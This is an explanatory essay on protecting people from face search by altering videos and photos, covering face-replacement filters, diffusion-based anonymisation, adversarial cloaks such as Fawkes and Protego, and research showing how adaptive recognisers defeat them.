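Device-side blurring and altering one's own video protect different people, so they hardly compete. Google's blurring feature protects bystanders from the person holding the camera, but it doesn't help people who film themselves and want viewers to see their face move. A filter that speakers apply to their own videos doesn't alter what a stranger records with camera glasses.

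### What stays in the file

The strongest of the five premises is that the alteration remains in every copy of the video, including reposts and screen recordings. If the speaker posts only the altered version, Clearview, PimEyes and any company founded later will all collect the same false face. This doesn't require the companies to agree to anything or a court to find out where they are based.

Altering a video protects the speaker only if the original stays out of reach. If the filter runs on a platform's servers, the platform receives the real face, and the speaker has to trust the company with it. The filter needs to run on the speaker's own phone or computer, and the speaker has to keep the original out of shared albums and avoid posting the same footage unaltered anywhere else. The speaker also cannot improve copies that other people have saved, even as recognition software gets better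 every year.

### Who gains

Effectively altering the face in a video protects the speaker from two kinds of face search. It stops a viewer from using the video to find the speaker's name, and it stops someone who already knows the name from using a headshot to find the speaker's videos.

For patients, the bigger worry is probably that someone will find the video by searching for their face. Few viewers will bother to find out who is talking about bipolar disorder, but a recruiter may well search for an applicant's face. An altered video would not come up in that search. Patients also benefit a lot from keeping their expressions, which a black box would hide.

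Whistleblowers have more to lose if they are identified, but altering their face helps them less, because their employer has a short list of suspects and may recognise the story itself. An altered face mainly protects them from the public, including angry strangers who might look up their home address.

Protesters benefit when the person who films a march alters the faces in the crowd before posting, because the video doesn't add to the footage that police and immigration agents could use to identify the protesters. Police and agents can still film the march themselves.

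Parents can alter a video to protect a child who is too young to consent to being posted online. The benefit is largest in the first years after posting, when a stranger could link the clip to a school photo, because a child's face becomes harder to match as it changes with age. Altering a video protects bystanders in the same way, though they depend on the person posting to do it.

### Objections

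Altering one's own video puts the work on the person in danger. A woman who fled a violent partner has to learn new software, while the company that scrapes faces changes nothing. This is unfair, and the argument for altering a video is only that it is sensible while the law is so weak. Someone can take this precaution and still think that scraping faces should be illegal.

One worry is that once face filters are common, courts and companies may treat posting an unaltered face as choosing to be searchable. The European Commission's guidelines reject this reasoning. It is more plausible in the United States, where the Seventh Circuit counted the public availability of plaintiffs' photos against them. Building the filter into every phone would remove most of the effort of using it, but the phone maker would then decide whether to keep it.

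Altering a video can stop a face search from linking it to other pictures of the speaker, such as a friend's tagged wedding photo. The speaker can still be found through those pictures, but preventing that link is all that the example of the patient and the recruiter requires. Such pictures are a reason to use the filter, because someone whose face appears nowhere else online has much less to fear from a face search, which would have nothing to match.

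The objection about deception is harder to answer. Viewers can see that a blurred speaker is hiding, but a natural-looking false face gives no such sign. They may judge a witness by a false age or appearance, and a harasser or fraudster could use the same filter. Gafni and colleagues acknowledged that people may misuse face replacement to make misleading videos, and called their own application benign. Their filter limits the deception somewhat by keeping the speaker's skin tone and producing a similar-looking person.

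The filter probably gives wrongdoers little that they do not already have. They can wear a mask, stay off camera or use ordinary deepfake software. The filter does not change the platform's account records, so police with a warrant can still ask who uploaded the video. It would defeat a search like the one that found Burrows only if the fugitive controlled the picture, and Burrows's retirement party photo was on someone else's website.

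Honest users can reduce the deception by putting a notice on the video, and EU law now requires a hidden one. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that tools which generate synthetic images or video must include a machine-readable mark identifying their output as artificially generated or manipulated. New tools have had to comply since 2 August 2026 and older ones since 2 December. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A tool that invents faces seems to fall within this rule. The drawback for the speaker is that the mark also shows an attacker which faces are false and therefore worth attacking, although a filter that is safe only while nobody suspects it would fail Kerckhoffs's test even without the mark.

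The false face may also look like a real person. If the filter's faces are as varied as real ones, an invented face would match roughly as many strangers in PimEyes's gallery as a real face does. An angry viewer who searched for the speaker would find only innocent strangers. Many earlier methods were worse because they pasted in a face from an existing dataset, so a search could lead directly to the person whose face was used.

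No filter can check a new face against every photo on the internet. Using a different face for each video would at least keep the same stranger from being blamed every time, but regular viewers would then struggle to follow a speaker who posts every week. A visible notice that the face is invented would help more, because viewers would know that a search is pointless. However, the video would lose some of the natural look that Gafni and colleagues wanted, and an angry enough viewer may search anyway.

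## How does a video filter change identity but keep the expression?

The filter that Gafni and colleagues published in 2019 depends on how recognition networks process a face. The early layers of a network like ArcFace respond to local detail, such as edges, shading and the curve of a lip. Later layers combine that detail into larger patterns, and the last layer outputs the embedding. A smile changes the output of the early layers a lot but should barely change the embedding. It should therefore be possible to make a picture that matches the speaker's frame in the early layers but produces a different embedding.

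Earlier de-identification methods worked only on still pictures, mostly small black-and-white ones. Face-swapping software could handle video, but it had to be trained again for every pair of people, typically on thousands of images of each. The 2019 filter uses one network for everybody, so a speaker can apply it without training anything.

### One frame through the filter

Suppose a woman has filmed herself talking and wants to alter the clip. She first gives the filter one ordinary photo of herself, which doesn't have to come from the clip. A recognition network turns the photo into an embedding, and the filter reuses that embedding for every frame. Each frame then goes through these steps:

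1. A detector draws a square box around her face.
2. A landmark program marks 68 points on the face.
3. The software aligns the face, bringing those points as close as it can to the points of an average face.
4. A network called the encoder compresses the aligned face into a list of numbers.
5. The filter appends the embedding of her photo to this list.
6. A network called the decoder expands the combined list into a picture of a new face, 256 pixels square in the better version, and a mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1.
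7. The software undoes the rotation and scaling, then blends the new face with the original frame. If $x$ is the original pixel, $y$ the new one and $m$ the mask value, the blended pixel is $z = m\,y + (1-m)\,x$.
8. It pastes the result into the frame, inside the outline that the 68 points form. Her hair, ears and background are still the real ones.

The filter uses a photo of the speaker to produce a face that recognition software won't match to her. The decoder is trained to move away from whichever embedding it receives, so it needs the embedding of her face. When the developers left the embedding out, the new faces had noticeable flaws.

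The mask makes the result more realistic. If she touches her cheek or wears glasses, a mask value near 0 keeps the real hand or the real frames. A version without the mask drew bad face edges and handled glasses poorly. Training also penalises large masks, so the filter keeps as much of the real picture as it can. This makes the result look natural but leaves more of her real appearance in the video.

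### The weight that controls identity

The developers trained the better version on about 500,000 face pictures from celebrity photos and 1,000 videos. For each picture, the software rotates, stretches and warps the face, and the network has to produce a face that fits the unwarped original. This stops the network from just copying its input.

Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, a score that adds up several kinds of error. The loss includes the difference between the output and the original, both pixel by pixel and along edges, and a penalty for looking fake. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell real faces from generated ones, and the penalty rises when it recognizes the output as generated. Researchers call this arrangement a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

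The part of the loss that changes identity is the perceptual loss. It uses a ready-made recognition network to compare pictures layer by layer. Write $a_n^r$ for the output of that network's $n\times n$ layer when it processes picture $r$. The distance between two pictures at that layer is

$$\ell_n(r_1,r_2)=c_n\,\lVert a_n^{r_1}-a_n^{r_2}\rVert_1,$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences, scaled by $c_n$ to allow for the size of the layer. With $x$ for the original frame, $t$ for the photo of the speaker and $z$ for the filter's output, the perceptual loss is

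$$\mathcal{L}_p=\ell_{112}(x,z)+\ell_{56}(x,z)+\ell_{28}(x,z)+\ell_{7}(t,z)-\lambda\,\ell_{1}(t,z).$$

The first three terms come from early layers and tie the output to the frame's texture, lighting and expression. The $7\times7$ term keeps the output broadly similar to the speaker's photo. During training, $x$ and $t$ are the same picture. The last term compares embeddings and has a minus sign, so the network lowers its loss by making the output's embedding *more* different from the speaker's.

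The weight $\lambda$ sets how much visible change the network will make for a given change in the embedding. If altering the nose adds 0.01 to the first four terms, the alteration lowers the total loss only if it moves the embedding by more than $0.01/\lambda$. Doubling $\lambda$ halves that threshold.

Gafni and colleagues call $\lambda$ the only important setting to tune. The other weights in the perceptual loss only correct for the size of each layer, and they picked the weights on the mask arbitrarily. In their pictures, the face looks steadily less like the original as $\lambda$ rises. At a low value, the speaker is still recognisable. A high value can ruin the picture. When they trained the smaller version of the network at full strength from the start, its output collapsed into an unnatural blur, so they had to raise $\lambda$ in four steps, from $10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. They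 could train the larger version at $2\times10^{-6}$ throughout.

One weakness of this design is that only the last term removes identity, and it measures identity with a single recogniser. The encoder's list still describes the speaker's real face, and a shortcut between the encoder and decoder lets some detail bypass the list. Identity cues that this recogniser does not detect could therefore remain in the filtered video.

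### What the 2019 tests found

The altered videos looked real enough that most people would not notice the filter in passing. Twenty viewers who knew what kind of alteration to look for tried to tell real clips from altered ones, and were right 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only eight videos and the viewers' scores varied a lot (a standard deviation of 13 points), so the true average for viewers like these could be between about 48% and 60%.

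People also struggled to recognise the altered faces. The developers took pictures of five people from one television show, all of the same ethnicity and with similar hair, and asked viewers to match them to reference photos. Viewers matched the real pictures easily. With the filtered pictures, their answers had little to do with who the person was.

The developers then tested recognition software on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark built from photos of public figures. They altered one photo in each same-person pair and set the software to a false accept rate of 0.001. The true positive rate, the share of same-person pairs that the software matches, fell from 0.986 to 0.038. This recogniser and the one in the filter's own loss had been trained on the same photo collection, which gave the filter an advantage. But the filter worked about as well against a recogniser trained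 on a different collection, whose true positive rate fell from 0.965 to 0.035.

If the filter had removed every trace of the speaker, the altered photo would match her about as often as a stranger's photo does, or 0.1% of the time. The measured rate was 38 times higher. Some of that gap probably doesn't come from features specific to her, because the filter keeps skin tone, and strangers within some groups match more often than average.

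The developers also took videos of six celebrities and used ArcFace to rank 54,000 people by how likely each was to be the person on screen. In the original videos, the right person's median rank was 1 for all six. The table gives the median rank after the better version of the filter was applied. If the altered face gave no clue to identity, the right person's rank would be random, typically about 27,000.

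| Person | Median rank after the filter | Position among 54,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah J. Parker | 408 | top 0.8% |
| Billy Corgan | 901 | top 1.7% |
| Steven Yeun | 1,069 | top 2.0% |
| Simone Biles | 1,725 | top 3.2% |
| Scarlett Johansson | 4,493 | top 8.3% |
| Selena Gomez | 8,058 | top 15% |

All six ranks are in the top 15%. If the ranks were random, the chance of that would be about $0.15^6$, or one in 90,000, so some information about identity remains. Sex and skin tone must explain part of this, but they can't easily explain all of it in Parker's case, because a rank of 408 is what you would expect from narrowing 54,000 people down to about 800 and then guessing.

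How much this matters depends on the size of the gallery. In PimEyes's collection of 3.5 billion images, the top 0.8% is still about 26 million pictures, too many for anyone to look through. In a company with 100 staff photos, it is less than one person. If each of the other 99 employees had a 0.76% chance of outranking the speaker, the speaker would come first nearly half the time. This is a rough extrapolation from one celebrity, and using the average of the six medians, 2,776, would put about five colleagues ahead of the speaker. Still, the estimate suggests that the filter would be weak protection against an employer with staff photos.

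All of these tests used ready-made recognisers, so they only cover an unaware attacker. Gafni and colleagues did not train a recogniser on the filter's output, as an adaptive attacker would. This is a serious gap, because Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) reversed several later filters of the same general design in *HYDRO*.

### Erasing the face first

Some generators avoid the leak by never receiving the real face. These inpainting methods cut the face out of the picture and use a network to fill the hole with an invented face. DeepPrivacy (2019), a well-known example, gives its network the surrounding picture and five key points on the face. CIAGAN (2020) also uses inpainting, but it can only choose from a fixed set of new identities.

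Inpainting gives strong privacy because it removes the original face, but this also removes the expression. Rosberg and colleagues note that DeepPrivacy keeps the pose to some extent but neglects expression, gaze, sex and age. Five points cannot describe a half-smile, so the network either makes one up or leaves it out.

*NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) compared its own filter, which starts from the whole face, with an inpainting version that used the same mask and the same settings for steering identity. On 1,000 people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photos, the recogniser AdaFace re-identified 0.1% of faces after the whole-face filter and none after inpainting. But inpainting made the error in expression 56% larger and the error in gaze 37% larger, and it more than doubled the error in head pose. The whole-face filter is therefore the better choice for someone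 who wants viewers to see how they feel, at least against an unaware attacker.

### Starting from noise

NullFace uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time over dozens of steps, guided by a text prompt or an embedding.

To edit an existing photo, the software first finds the starting noise, and the noise at each step, from which the model would reproduce that photo. This is called inversion. Running the steps again with different steering produces a new face with much of the original pose, gaze and expression, which the noise preserves. Inversion lets Kung and colleagues use a public image generator without training it further.

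The steering works through a simple formula. Let $\epsilon(c)$ be the noise that the model predicts when an embedding $c$ steers it, and $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ the noise it predicts with no identity given. The filter uses

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+g\,\bigl[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the direction in which the embedding pulls the picture, and the guidance scale $g$ sets how strongly. NullFace flips the sign of every number in the speaker's embedding and steers the picture towards the result with $g=10$. *Reverse Personalization* (Kung, Varanka and Sebe, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, leaves the embedding unchanged and sets $g=-10$, which pushes the picture away from the speaker. The guidance scale has much the same effect as $\lambda$ in the 2019 loss, but a user can change it for each picture without retraining.

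The follow-up was meant to fix a problem with flipped embeddings, which may not correspond to any possible human face. Its pictures scored better for quality but hid people less well. The table shows results from *Reverse Personalization* for six filters on 4,500 people from FFHQ, a collection of varied face photos. SwinFace and AdaFace are face recognisers. Lower numbers are better in every column.

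| Filter | Re-identified by SwinFace | Re-identified by AdaFace | Error in expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| NullFace | 0.8% | 0.4% | 9.9 |
| RiDDLE (edits the face inside a GAN) | 2.0% | 0.5% | 10.0 |
| Reverse Personalization | 4.8% | 2.0% | 9.4 |
| DeepPrivacy2 (GAN inpainting) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 10.1 |
| LDFA (diffusion inpainting) | 21.0% | 11.4% | 10.4 |
| FAMS (diffusion, learned from face swaps) | 24.1% | 13.9% | 8.8 |

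FAMS kept expressions best but hid identities worst, an expected trade-off. LDFA's result is more surprising. It erases the face before drawing a new one, yet AdaFace still re-identified 11.4% of people. The re-identification rate probably depends on how much of the head the software erases and how closely the new face has to fit what is left.

*Controllable Localized Face Anonymization via Diffusion Inpainting* (Salar, Liu and Zhao, 2025) supports this with an experiment that used a diffusion model to redraw the faces of male celebrities while keeping chosen features real, as an eye doctor might need to do to show a patient's eyes. When the model redrew the whole face, the re-identification rate was 0.5%. It rose to 2.1% with real lips, 3.7% with real eyes and 9.7% with a real nose. With the eyes, nose and lips all real, it reached 24%. So keeping either the eyes or the mouth, which carry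 most of an expression, raises the rate by a fairly small amount, but the rate climbs steeply when a filter keeps several features together.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Salar and colleagues reported a re-identification rate of 29.9% for FAMS on FFHQ photos, using the FaceNet recogniser. The NullFace paper reported 5.6% for the same filter, photo collection and type of recogniser. The teams used different samples of people and may have counted a match differently. A new filter's rate is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other rates in the same table, and the filter's developers usually chose the competing filters and the settings.

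Diffusion filters have two other weaknesses. Raising the guidance scale hides people better, but the supplement to *Reverse Personalization* shows that it also distorts expression, gaze and pose. All the filters in that comparison also struggled with extreme or unusual expressions, probably because the image generators' training data contained few of them. This is a problem for a patient who wants viewers to see a grimace of pain.

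### Keeping the new face steady

In video, the new face must also stay consistent from one frame to the next. If the filter generates a slightly different nose in each frame, the face flickers. Wei and colleagues argue that researchers have given this problem too little attention and design most methods for still pictures. They add that the methods need too much computation for live use, especially those based on diffusion.

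The 2019 filter treats each frame separately, yet Gafni and colleagues report no visible instability. They credit this partly to changing the picture as little as possible. The filter also adds no random noise when it runs and uses the same photo of the speaker throughout, which probably helps because nearly identical frames should then produce nearly identical faces. Gafni and colleagues support their claim of stability with sample videos but don't measure flicker. They also use "live" in the paper's title and claim high frame rates, but they don't give a speed.

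HYDRO, the filter from Rosberg and colleagues, is a direct descendant. It too produces a new face and a mask, then blends them with the original frame. Its identity loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{id}=1+\cos\bigl(I(x),I(z)\bigr),$$

where $I$ gives the embedding and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The loss reaches its minimum of 0 when the new face's embedding points in exactly the opposite direction to the speaker's. Other terms preserve expression, pose and gaze. One of them uses a small network that learns what a matching pair of eyes looks like, because many earlier filters produced blurry eyes or left out the pupils.

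HYDRO then adds a little noise to the new face and removes it with a single diffusion step, to destroy traces that an attacker could use to reverse the filter. Ready-made face recognisers almost never matched its output to the original person. On a professional graphics card, HYDRO takes 62 milliseconds per picture, or about 16 frames a second, compared with about 23 without the diffusion step. Ordinary video runs at 25 or 30, so HYDRO is not quite fast enough for a live stream on that hardware. It could process a 30-second clip in about a minute.

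Like its predecessor, HYDRO has no component that compares frames. Heads turned far to the side and hands covering much of the face still cause visible flaws. An older filter called FIT did worse on such poses and often left the original identity in place, which would expose a speaker who looked to the side.

Finding the face takes part of the processing time, so software can run faster by not searching for it in every frame. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a package that applies many de-identification methods to video, detects the face in some frames and reuses the same box for the frames in between. This makes processing much faster but slightly less accurate. It's a sensible default for someone sitting still, but if the head moves quickly, part of the real face could fall outside the box.

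Diffusion is much slower. Reverse Personalization takes about 13 seconds to process one large picture on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. A 30-second clip at 30 frames a second has 900 frames, so it would take more than three hours. The result would also flicker, because the filter does nothing to keep faces consistent between frames.

One way to keep a generated video consistent is to let the model reuse information from the previous frame. *StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It replaces a person's whole body in video, mainly so that researchers can train other software on the footage. When a diffusion model generates a picture, each patch draws on information from other patches through a weighted average called attention. StablePrivacy stores these attention features for the previous frame and adds them to the current frame's, so a sleeve in the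 current frame can draw on the same sleeve in the previous one.

StablePrivacy also feeds in features from a copy of the original lightly blurred with noise, to keep the scene's structure and visual style. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this carries over some clothing type and colour, which can help software recognise a person. They accept this leak because the features make the footage more useful. At a similar level of privacy, the version with them scored 9.5 points higher on their measure of usefulness. Someone hiding from an ex-partner might prefer to leave these features out.

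For a person talking to a camera, it's more efficient to generate the new face only once. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva, 2026) describes AnonNET, a system that splits a video into scenes and picks the frame in each scene where the speaker looks most directly at the camera. Software estimates the speaker's age, sex, race and emotion from that frame and turns them into a text prompt, such as a portrait of a middle-aged woman with a neutral expression. A diffusion model erases the face and draws a new one to fit the prompt. The system then compares the new face's embedding with the original's and tries again if they are too similar. Finally, an animation program makes the new face copy the speaker's head movements, blinks and lip movements.

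The filter uses one invented face for every frame in a scene, so there is little flicker. Egin and colleagues used a general-purpose image network to measure the average difference between neighbouring frames. The score was 0.013 after the filter and 0.011 before on one set of videos, and 0.022 against 0.021 on a second. On a third, the altered videos were slightly steadier than the originals, at 0.007 against 0.008. This is good evidence that the new face stays consistent from frame to frame, but the score doesn't measure whether the expressions are right.

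The approach also saves a lot of computing. AnonNET processed 50,000 short clips in 160 to 185 hours on one A100 GPU, depending on the animation program. That is 12 to 13 seconds per clip, about as long as Reverse Personalization needs for a single picture. The system can't be used on a live call, because it needs the whole scene before it can choose its frame and is too slow, but someone editing a video before posting it could easily wait that long.

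AnonNET's re-identification rates come from still pictures only. On CelebA-HQ, a recogniser trained on the VGGFace2 collection identified the right person in 4.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% for DeepPrivacy and 0.4% for CIAGAN. With a recogniser trained on another collection, AnonNET had the lowest rate at 1.7%, compared with 3.6% for DeepPrivacy and 2.2% for CIAGAN. AnonNET therefore hides people about as well as these older inpainting methods. Its pictures also look far better than CIAGAN's, scoring 4.2 for quality compared with 1.0 for CIAGAN and 4.0 for the originals.

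In tests on still pictures, AnonNET's new face kept the original's expression, as judged by software, in 75% of CelebA-HQ photos but only 53% of LFW photos, which are smaller and messier. The animation step should restore much of the expression in video, but it cannot correct a wrong guess about the speaker's sex or age, because that guess goes straight into the prompt. The system also failed to anonymise 321 of 13,233 LFW photos, or 2.4%. It doesn't yet handle scenes with more than one person, and it leaves the speaker's voice unaltered.

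## Can a photo stay recognisable to friends and unreadable to machines?

Face replacement suits a speaker who wants to stay a stranger to viewers, but it would spoil a wedding photo, where friends want to see the couple. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between bystanders and subjects. A filter can replace bystanders' faces because viewers don't mind who they are, but friends expect to recognise the subjects. Cloaks are meant for subjects, since friends can still recognise a cloaked face.

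### Computing a cloak

A recogniser processes a cropped face as a grid of numbers, with about 37,600 brightness values for a crop of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours. A recognition network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so software can calculate whether raising each value slightly would move the embedding towards or away from some other face. A cloak changes each value in the direction that helps, so the small effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes would mostly cancel out. As a result, a change that people barely notice can move the embedding a long way.

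Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, built a cloak called TIP-IM on this principle. It starts with the user's photo $x$ and a photo $t$ of a target, someone else whom the recogniser should see instead. If $f$ gives the embedding, the software looks for a cloaked photo $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x')-f(t)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert^2,\qquad |x'_i-x_i|\le 12\ \text{for every value } i.$$

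The total falls as the cloaked photo's embedding approaches the target's and moves away from the user's own. The limit of 12 is on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The software takes 50 small steps, each time using whichever of its ten targets helps most, then pulling back any value that has moved too far. An extra penalty discourages unnatural-looking results, and raising it makes the photo look better but weakens the protection.

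### When the recogniser is a different one

The user can't inspect the recogniser that PimEyes or Clearview runs, so the software computes the cloak against a public recogniser and relies on the effect carrying over to others, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is unreliable because each network learns to use fine detail differently, depending on its design and training photos. A change that pushes one network's embedding steadily in one direction may affect another's little more than random noise would.

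Yang and colleagues measured transfer by cloaking one photo of each of 500 people and using the cloaked photos to search a gallery of about 10,000 photos. The gallery held other, unaltered photos of the same people and of the targets. The table gives the results for cloaks computed against ArcFace.

| Recogniser used for the search | Top result is a target | Top result is not the real person | Real person is not in the top five |
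|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (the one the cloak was built for) | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| MobileFace | 69.8% | 79.4% | 68.8% |
| ResNet50 | 56.0% | 70.4% | 56.8% |
| FaceNet | 32.8% | 73.4% | 63.4% |
| SphereFace | 13.2% | 85.2% | 76.6% |
| CosFace | 11.4% | 84.0% | 73.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a protection rate above 95%, but only the ArcFace row reaches it. CosFace matched the cloaked face to one of the intended targets only 11.4% of the time. The results were better in the other two columns, which matter most to the user, because a cloak can fail to imitate the target and still hide the user. Weak recognisers also miss people in unaltered photos, which may partly explain the high figures for SphereFace and CosFace.

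*Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic Attacks* (2023) criticises TIP-IM for its 70.4% result on ResNet50 and adds that the real person usually stays in the top five. Yang and colleagues themselves found that this happened 43% of the time, so "usually" is too strong, but that rate is still a problem for anyone whose photo goes to a human reviewer with a list of candidates.

Later cloaks try to improve transfer by working against several recognisers at once. *Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computed cloaks against three recognisers together and tested them on two others. It measured the share of a person's photos that a search returns. For someone with 50 photos in the gallery, this is the share of the top 50 results that show that person. The cloaks reduced it from 98% to 34% with MagFace and from 82% to 20% with FaceNet. These are large reductions, but a search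 that returns a third of someone's photos has still found that person.

### Hiding a photo or poisoning a collection

TIP-IM and Protego are meant to stop a search from connecting the posted photo with other photos of the same person. Only Protego was designed with video in mind. Computing a separate cloak for every frame would take very long, and older reusable cloaks are made for faces pointing at the camera, so they can look like a ghostly second face when the head turns. Protego learns one pattern for each user on a flattened map of the face, where each spot always corresponds to the same feature, such as the tip of the nose. For each frame, the software estimates the pose and expression and bends the pattern to fit. This takes 93 milliseconds per image on a fast gaming graphics card, so a 30-second clip at 30 frames a second would take about a minute and a half.

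Fawkes (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) is meant instead to protect people from photos they don't control, such as a street camera's or a stalker's. Suppose a company trains a recogniser on photos that Alice has posted under her own name. If she has cloaked all of them towards someone who looks very different, the recogniser learns the wrong features for Alice and fails to recognise her in an ordinary photo taken on the street. Security researchers call this data poisoning. LowKey, another tool, works on the same principle, and its developers also modelled the processing that a photo goes through before recognition.

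Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and every time in their tests of services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. They warned that Fawkes depends on users cloaking most of the photos of themselves online, which is hard when friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of them.

The two kinds of cloak work similarly against a large face search, which can use a finished recogniser without training on anybody's photos. A Fawkes photo in the search gallery protects Alice only if its embedding is far from those of her ordinary photos, and Protego relies on the same distance. The cloaks differ in how well they work when an ordinary photo of her is also available. If her normal headshot is on a staff page, Protego can still hide a single clip, because the search only has to fail to match the clip to the headshot. Poisoning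 with Fawkes fails in that case because a new photo of her will match the headshot.

### Waiting for a better recogniser

The main objection to cloaks comes from Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A photo's cloak is fixed when the user posts it, but the collector chooses a recogniser afterwards and can switch again every year. The cloak therefore has to work against every recogniser, including those not yet built, while a new recogniser only has to beat the cloaks already in the collection. Users can put better cloaks on new photos, but the collector can ignore those and keep using the old photos, since an adult's face changes slowly.

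Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested cloaking tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They cloaked all the posted photos of one person and measured how often a recogniser misidentified that person's uncloaked photos, then repeated the test with 20 different people. The cloaks worked against a standard recogniser of the time, which misidentified 55% to 77% of these uncloaked photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who hadn't used cloaks.

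They then tried newer recognisers whose developers had not set out to defeat cloaks. The Fawkes update of April 2021 fooled the recogniser it targeted 100% of the time, but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the team had adapted to faces. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The original Fawkes had about 500,000 downloads, yet it seriously misled only the recogniser it had been built on, so collectors using most other recognisers could identify people in cloaked photos without waiting for a newer one.

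Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had already used the original version. When half of a person's photos had the old cloak and half had the new one, the error rate of the recogniser that the new cloak was built to fool fell from 100% to 6%.

A collector who does not want to wait can use the cloaking tool to make training data for a recogniser. The team ran Fawkes and LowKey on photos of half the celebrities, and a recogniser trained on the results identified the other cloaked users as reliably as people without cloaks. The team also trained a detector that picked out cloaked photos with 99.8% precision, so using a cloak can itself draw attention.

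The experiments favoured the collector in some ways, since they used clean, pre-aligned photos of celebrities and cloaked only one person at a time. They favoured the user in others, since every posted photo was cloaked and only the top result counted. A single uncloaked photo badly weakened the protection. Most adults had photos online before cloaks existed, and a collector could use those.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues aimed their objection at poisoning. They excluded misleading glasses worn in front of a camera, which the wearer can change when the recogniser changes, and face replacement, which removes the face that a better recogniser would need. Cloaks such as TIP-IM and Protego fall between poisoning and these two defences. They don't depend on what else is online, but a posted clip is as permanent as a poisoned photo and still contains the person's real face.

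Temporary protection may be enough. A man who criticises his employer in a clip may mainly fear being recognised in the next few months. Relying on a cloak is reasonable if he knows how long it will last, but he cannot test it against a private recogniser, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that the newest version of Fawkes failed against a recogniser that was already available. They conclude that people need legislation instead, although the unpaid fines against Clearview show that a law may do little by itself.

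### A lookalike instead of a cloak

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose PerceptFace, a method meant to keep working as face recognisers improve. It generates a different person's face that looks so similar to the original that friends take it for the same person, as they might with a celebrity's double. The method doesn't exploit a weakness in a particular network, so any good recogniser should classify the face as someone else's.

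The software uses ArcFace to turn the face into an embedding and a second network to record everything else, such as pose, lighting and hair. A small third network changes the embedding, and a generator draws a face from the changed embedding and the unchanged rest. The small network learns to solve

$$\max_{x'}\ S(x',x)\quad\text{with}\quad \cos\bigl(f(x'),f(x)\bigr)<\tau,$$

where $S$ measures how similar the two pictures look to people and $\tau$ is a limit on how similar their embeddings may be. An ordinary cloak does the opposite. It fixes how much the picture may change and gets as much privacy as it can within that limit. PerceptFace fixes the privacy and keeps as much of the appearance as it can.

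To estimate what people notice, the developers used an earlier study of how sensitive viewers are to each part of the face. In training, they penalised changes to the eyes and mouth most heavily and changes to the nose less. The network therefore tends to alter the nose more, and in some photos it comes out obviously too large.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared each altered photo with its own original, a harder test for a filter than comparing it with a different photo of the same person. At a false accept rate of 0.001, PerceptFace prevented a match more than 90% of the time on four public recognisers. It succeeded at least 99% of the time on the commercial services of Amazon and Face++, while Fawkes succeeded 17% to 19% of the time on Amazon and 2% to 3% on Face++. Wang's team attributes the decline since Fawkes's perfect scores in 2020 to updates by the services. That is plausible,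 but Shan and colleagues got those scores from a different test, in which the services trained on cloaked photos and were then tested on ordinary ones, so the results aren't directly comparable. Compression is another likely cause, since saving a cloaked picture as a JPEG weakened Fawkes noticeably and most platforms compress what people upload.

The evidence that people still recognise the face comes from 30 volunteers, who were asked to pick out every photo of a named celebrity from sets of nine. Each set had three photos of the celebrity, one of them altered. When they knew the celebrity, volunteers picked the altered photo in 513 of 564 cases (91%). Having two unaltered photos in the same set for comparison made this easier, and most pictures showed the upper body, so hair, build and clothes could also help. The paper gives no score for the same photos unaltered and doesn't report how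 often volunteers wrongly picked other people.

PerceptFace relies on this kind of context. Friends who see a photo of someone playing football don't look closely at the details of the face. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say it is therefore unsuitable for selfies and portraits, where the face is the main thing to look at. For the same reason, it is unsuitable for most clips of someone talking to a phone.

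They also concede that someone who collects many pairs of altered and unaltered photos could train a network to defeat PerceptFace. To counter this, they suggest managing the tool securely and limiting how often anyone can use it.

### Training on altered faces

In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) criticise evaluations for frequently assuming an attacker who is unaware of the anonymisation, as the published tests of PerceptFace and TIP-IM do. Guo and Du (2026) tested an attacker who adapts in *FaceLinkGen*. They argue that people and machines use much the same information to recognise a face, so a filter cannot remove what machines need and keep what people need. If they are right, any photo that friends recognise will contain enough information for a suitably trained recogniser to identify the person.

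Researchers used four methods to alter photos from a large collection of celebrity pictures. The methods were TIP-IM, Protego, PerceptFace and WDP, a 2025 method that uses a diffusion model. For each method, they trained a copy of a face recogniser to give an altered photo nearly the same embedding that the original recogniser gives the unaltered photo. They trained it on only 2,048 images of 1,024 people, then tested it on different people. Each test had 192 searches in a gallery of 107,676 photos, of which 107,484 were unprotected photos of other people.

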